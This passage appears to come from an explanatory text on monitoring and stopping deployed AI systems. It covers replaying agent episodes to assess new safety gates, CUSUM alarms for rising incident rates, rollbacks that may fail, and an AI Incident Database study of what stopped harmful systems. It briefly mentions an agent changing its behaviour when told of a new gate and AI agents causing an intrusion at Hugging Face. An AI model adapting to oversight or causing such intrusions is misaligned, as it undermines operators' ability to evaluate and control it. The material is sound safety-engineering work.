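because in the remaining periods both versions cause the same incidents. If the old rate is at most 0.9% and the versions differ in at most 0.4% of periods, the new rate is at most 1.3%, which is still below the 1.38% line. The bound quickly becomes useless for larger changes, since it treats every difference as an incident.

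*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for AI agents. The method replays recorded episodes from the old system under the new rules until the first point where the two would act differently. If they never differ, the recorded outcome still applies. If the new rules would stop the agent, the operator uses a value declared in advance for such a stop. If the agent would continue differently, the record doesn't show what happens next, so the operator has to rerun the episode from that point, find similar recorded cases or accept a range.

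The replay relies on two assumptions. The first is that everything the change is not supposed to affect, including the tools and the users, stays the same. The second is that the agent does not adapt to the change before it takes effect. In one test, telling the agent about a new safety gate made it abort more tasks than the replay had predicted.

The main test concerned two gates that refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. The operator would approve a gate if it could show that at most 25% of episodes caused harm and at least 37% succeeded. The old record of 7,200 episodes contained no refusals, so it left wide ranges:

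| Share of episodes with harm | Old record alone | With reruns | Live test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 24.4–34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% | Reject |
| Gate 2 | 10.0–45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% | Approve |

Rerunning only the blocked episodes led to the same decisions as the live test. It needed about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. An operator who had counted every refusal as a permanent stop would have put gate 1 at 24.45% and approved it by mistake.

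An incident log is also more informative if it records the step at which harm occurred. Suppose a new gate would have stopped an episode at its third step. If the log records only that harm occurred at some point, nobody can tell whether the gate would have prevented it. On 300 test episodes, Zhao, Xu and colleagues certified a harm rate of at most 6.4% for a gate when the log included the step, and at most 15.9% when it didn't.

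Almost none of the old record carried over when the AI model itself changed. The new model reproduced none of 99 recorded episodes, so $d$ is at least 97% with 95% confidence. The new model isn't necessarily more dangerous, since two models can take different steps and both finish safely. But an operator who relies on the old record must assume that the new model is no worse, and the replay can't support that assumption.

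### Detecting a rising rate

A system can also change without a new version, because its users, surroundings or attackers change. The average over a long record is then slow to reflect the change. Suppose the incident rate in the warning state is 0.7% for 5,000 periods and then jumps to 2.5%. The average over the whole record stays below 1.38% for another 3,000 periods, in which about 76 incidents occur.

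The statistician E. S. Page published a faster method in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. The operator chooses an acceptable rate $p_0$ and a rate $p_1$ that it wants to detect, and updates a score after every period:

$$S_t=\max\{0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t\},\qquad x_t=\begin{cases}\ln\dfrac{p_1}{p_0}&\text{after an incident}\\[2mm]\ln\dfrac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With rates of 0.7% and 2.5%, an incident adds 1.27 to the score and a clean period subtracts 0.018, so about 70 clean periods cancel one incident. The score can't fall below zero, so a long clean record can't build up a negative score that would delay the alarm.

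Suppose the alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold of 3.8. Four incidents within about 70 periods are enough to trigger it. While the incident rate stays at 0.7%, a false alarm occurs about once in 7,500 periods on average. If the rate jumps to 2.5%, the alarm sounds after about 240 periods and six incidents. A rise to only 1.5% takes about 700 periods to detect. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 shortens the delay after a jump to 2.5% to about 160 periods, but false alarms then occur about once every 1,900 periods.

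The last time the score was zero is a reasonable guess for when the change began, and the operator should compute new ranges from the periods after that. Unlike a confidence sequence, a CUSUM run indefinitely will eventually give a false alarm, so it is better suited to starting an investigation or a short pause than to proving a system unsafe. Clustered incidents and surges in reporting make false alarms more frequent than these figures suggest.

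### A stop that may fail

So far the operator's rollback has always worked at once. Suppose instead that each attempt takes effect with probability $s$ at the start of a period. If it fails, the system runs for that period as before, and the operator can try again. The value of attempting a rollback in the warning state is then

$$(1-s)\,Q$$

where $Q$ is the value of letting the system run for one more period and choosing well afterwards. If $Q$ is negative, the attempt is always better than continuing, however unreliable it is. But the whole system is worth less, because the operator can no longer count on getting out. The table shows the guaranteed values in the running example.

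| Chance that a rollback takes effect in a period | Average delay | Normal | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20.9 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 period | 15.6 | −9.4 |
| 20% | 4 periods | 6.8 | −24.9 |
| 10% | 9 periods | 0.6 | −36.0 |
| 0% | Forever | −10.6 | −55.9 |

If the chance could be below about 9%, an operator who uses maximin should not start the system. The incident rates are the same in every row, so a threshold based only on incidents would not account for this.

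The chance that a stop works is itself uncertain, and an interval MDP can treat it like any other range. Drills can narrow that range. After 29 successful drills in a row, the operator can be 95% confident that a stop fails at most 10% of the time under drill conditions. But drills mostly test the mechanism, and people often don't use a stop that works. Perez describes an escalator accident in Massachusetts in February 2026, in which riders passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. In aviation, pilots must abandon an unstable landing approach, but they do so only about 3% of the time.

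Delays also add up before anyone orders a pause. OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion at Hugging Face to its own agents. If a regulator makes the decision, the time allowed for reporting can add to the delay. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU AI Act allows between 2 and 15 days for serious incidents, depending on the harm. A regulator calculating an incident rate should therefore leave out the most recent exposure, because some incidents from that period may not have been reported yet.

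Stopping can also cause harm. In July 2013, firefighters put out a fire on a parked oil train in Quebec and, following the railway's instructions, left its engine off, which cut the supply to the air brakes. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people. The Cruise car also injured, or risked injuring, the pedestrian further with a maneuver meant to get it safely out of traffic. A model therefore needs a separate range for the chance of an incident when stopping, and uncertainty about that range can favor continuing, as uncertainty about the earlier version's safety record did.

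### What actually stopped AI systems

Perez examined how often anyone stopped an AI system that was causing harm. Two language models from different companies independently coded 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database, and Perez resolved disagreements by rules fixed in advance. This left 1,213 incidents in which the AI was central to the harm. In 972 of them, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was occurring. The other 241 stops came from these sources:

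| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Decision by a private organization, such as the developer | 76 |
| Order from a government agency | 58 |
| Court order | 41 |
| Cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| Technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

In 340 of the incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not. When a stop was available, people or safeguards used it about 41% of the time. In the remaining 632 incidents, no stop was available. Perez judged that 506 of these lacked the legal or institutional authority for a stop and 126 lacked the technology. Technology was mostly what was missing in cases of physical harm and in cases involving systems that act with little supervision.

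The study supports using a wide range for the chance that a stop works, rather than 20% or 41%, and considering separately whether someone has the authority to order the stop. A stop that prevents all harm rarely makes the news, so the database contains mainly failures. If 900 of 1,000 dangerous episodes ended quietly and only the other 100 became public, the stops would have worked 90% of the time, but the database would show almost none of those successes. Perez acknowledges this bias. The two language models also agreed in only about 60% of cases on whether a stop had been feasible, so the split between unused and missing stops is uncertain.

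The operator should also decide in advance what would end the pause. Perez points to the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had no set end date. Airlines could fly the aircraft again once they had made the required corrections, whether or not the accident investigation was finished. A repair creates a new version, so the evidence for restarting must come from tests of the repair, a supervised trial, or a replay of the episodes that the repair leaves unchanged.
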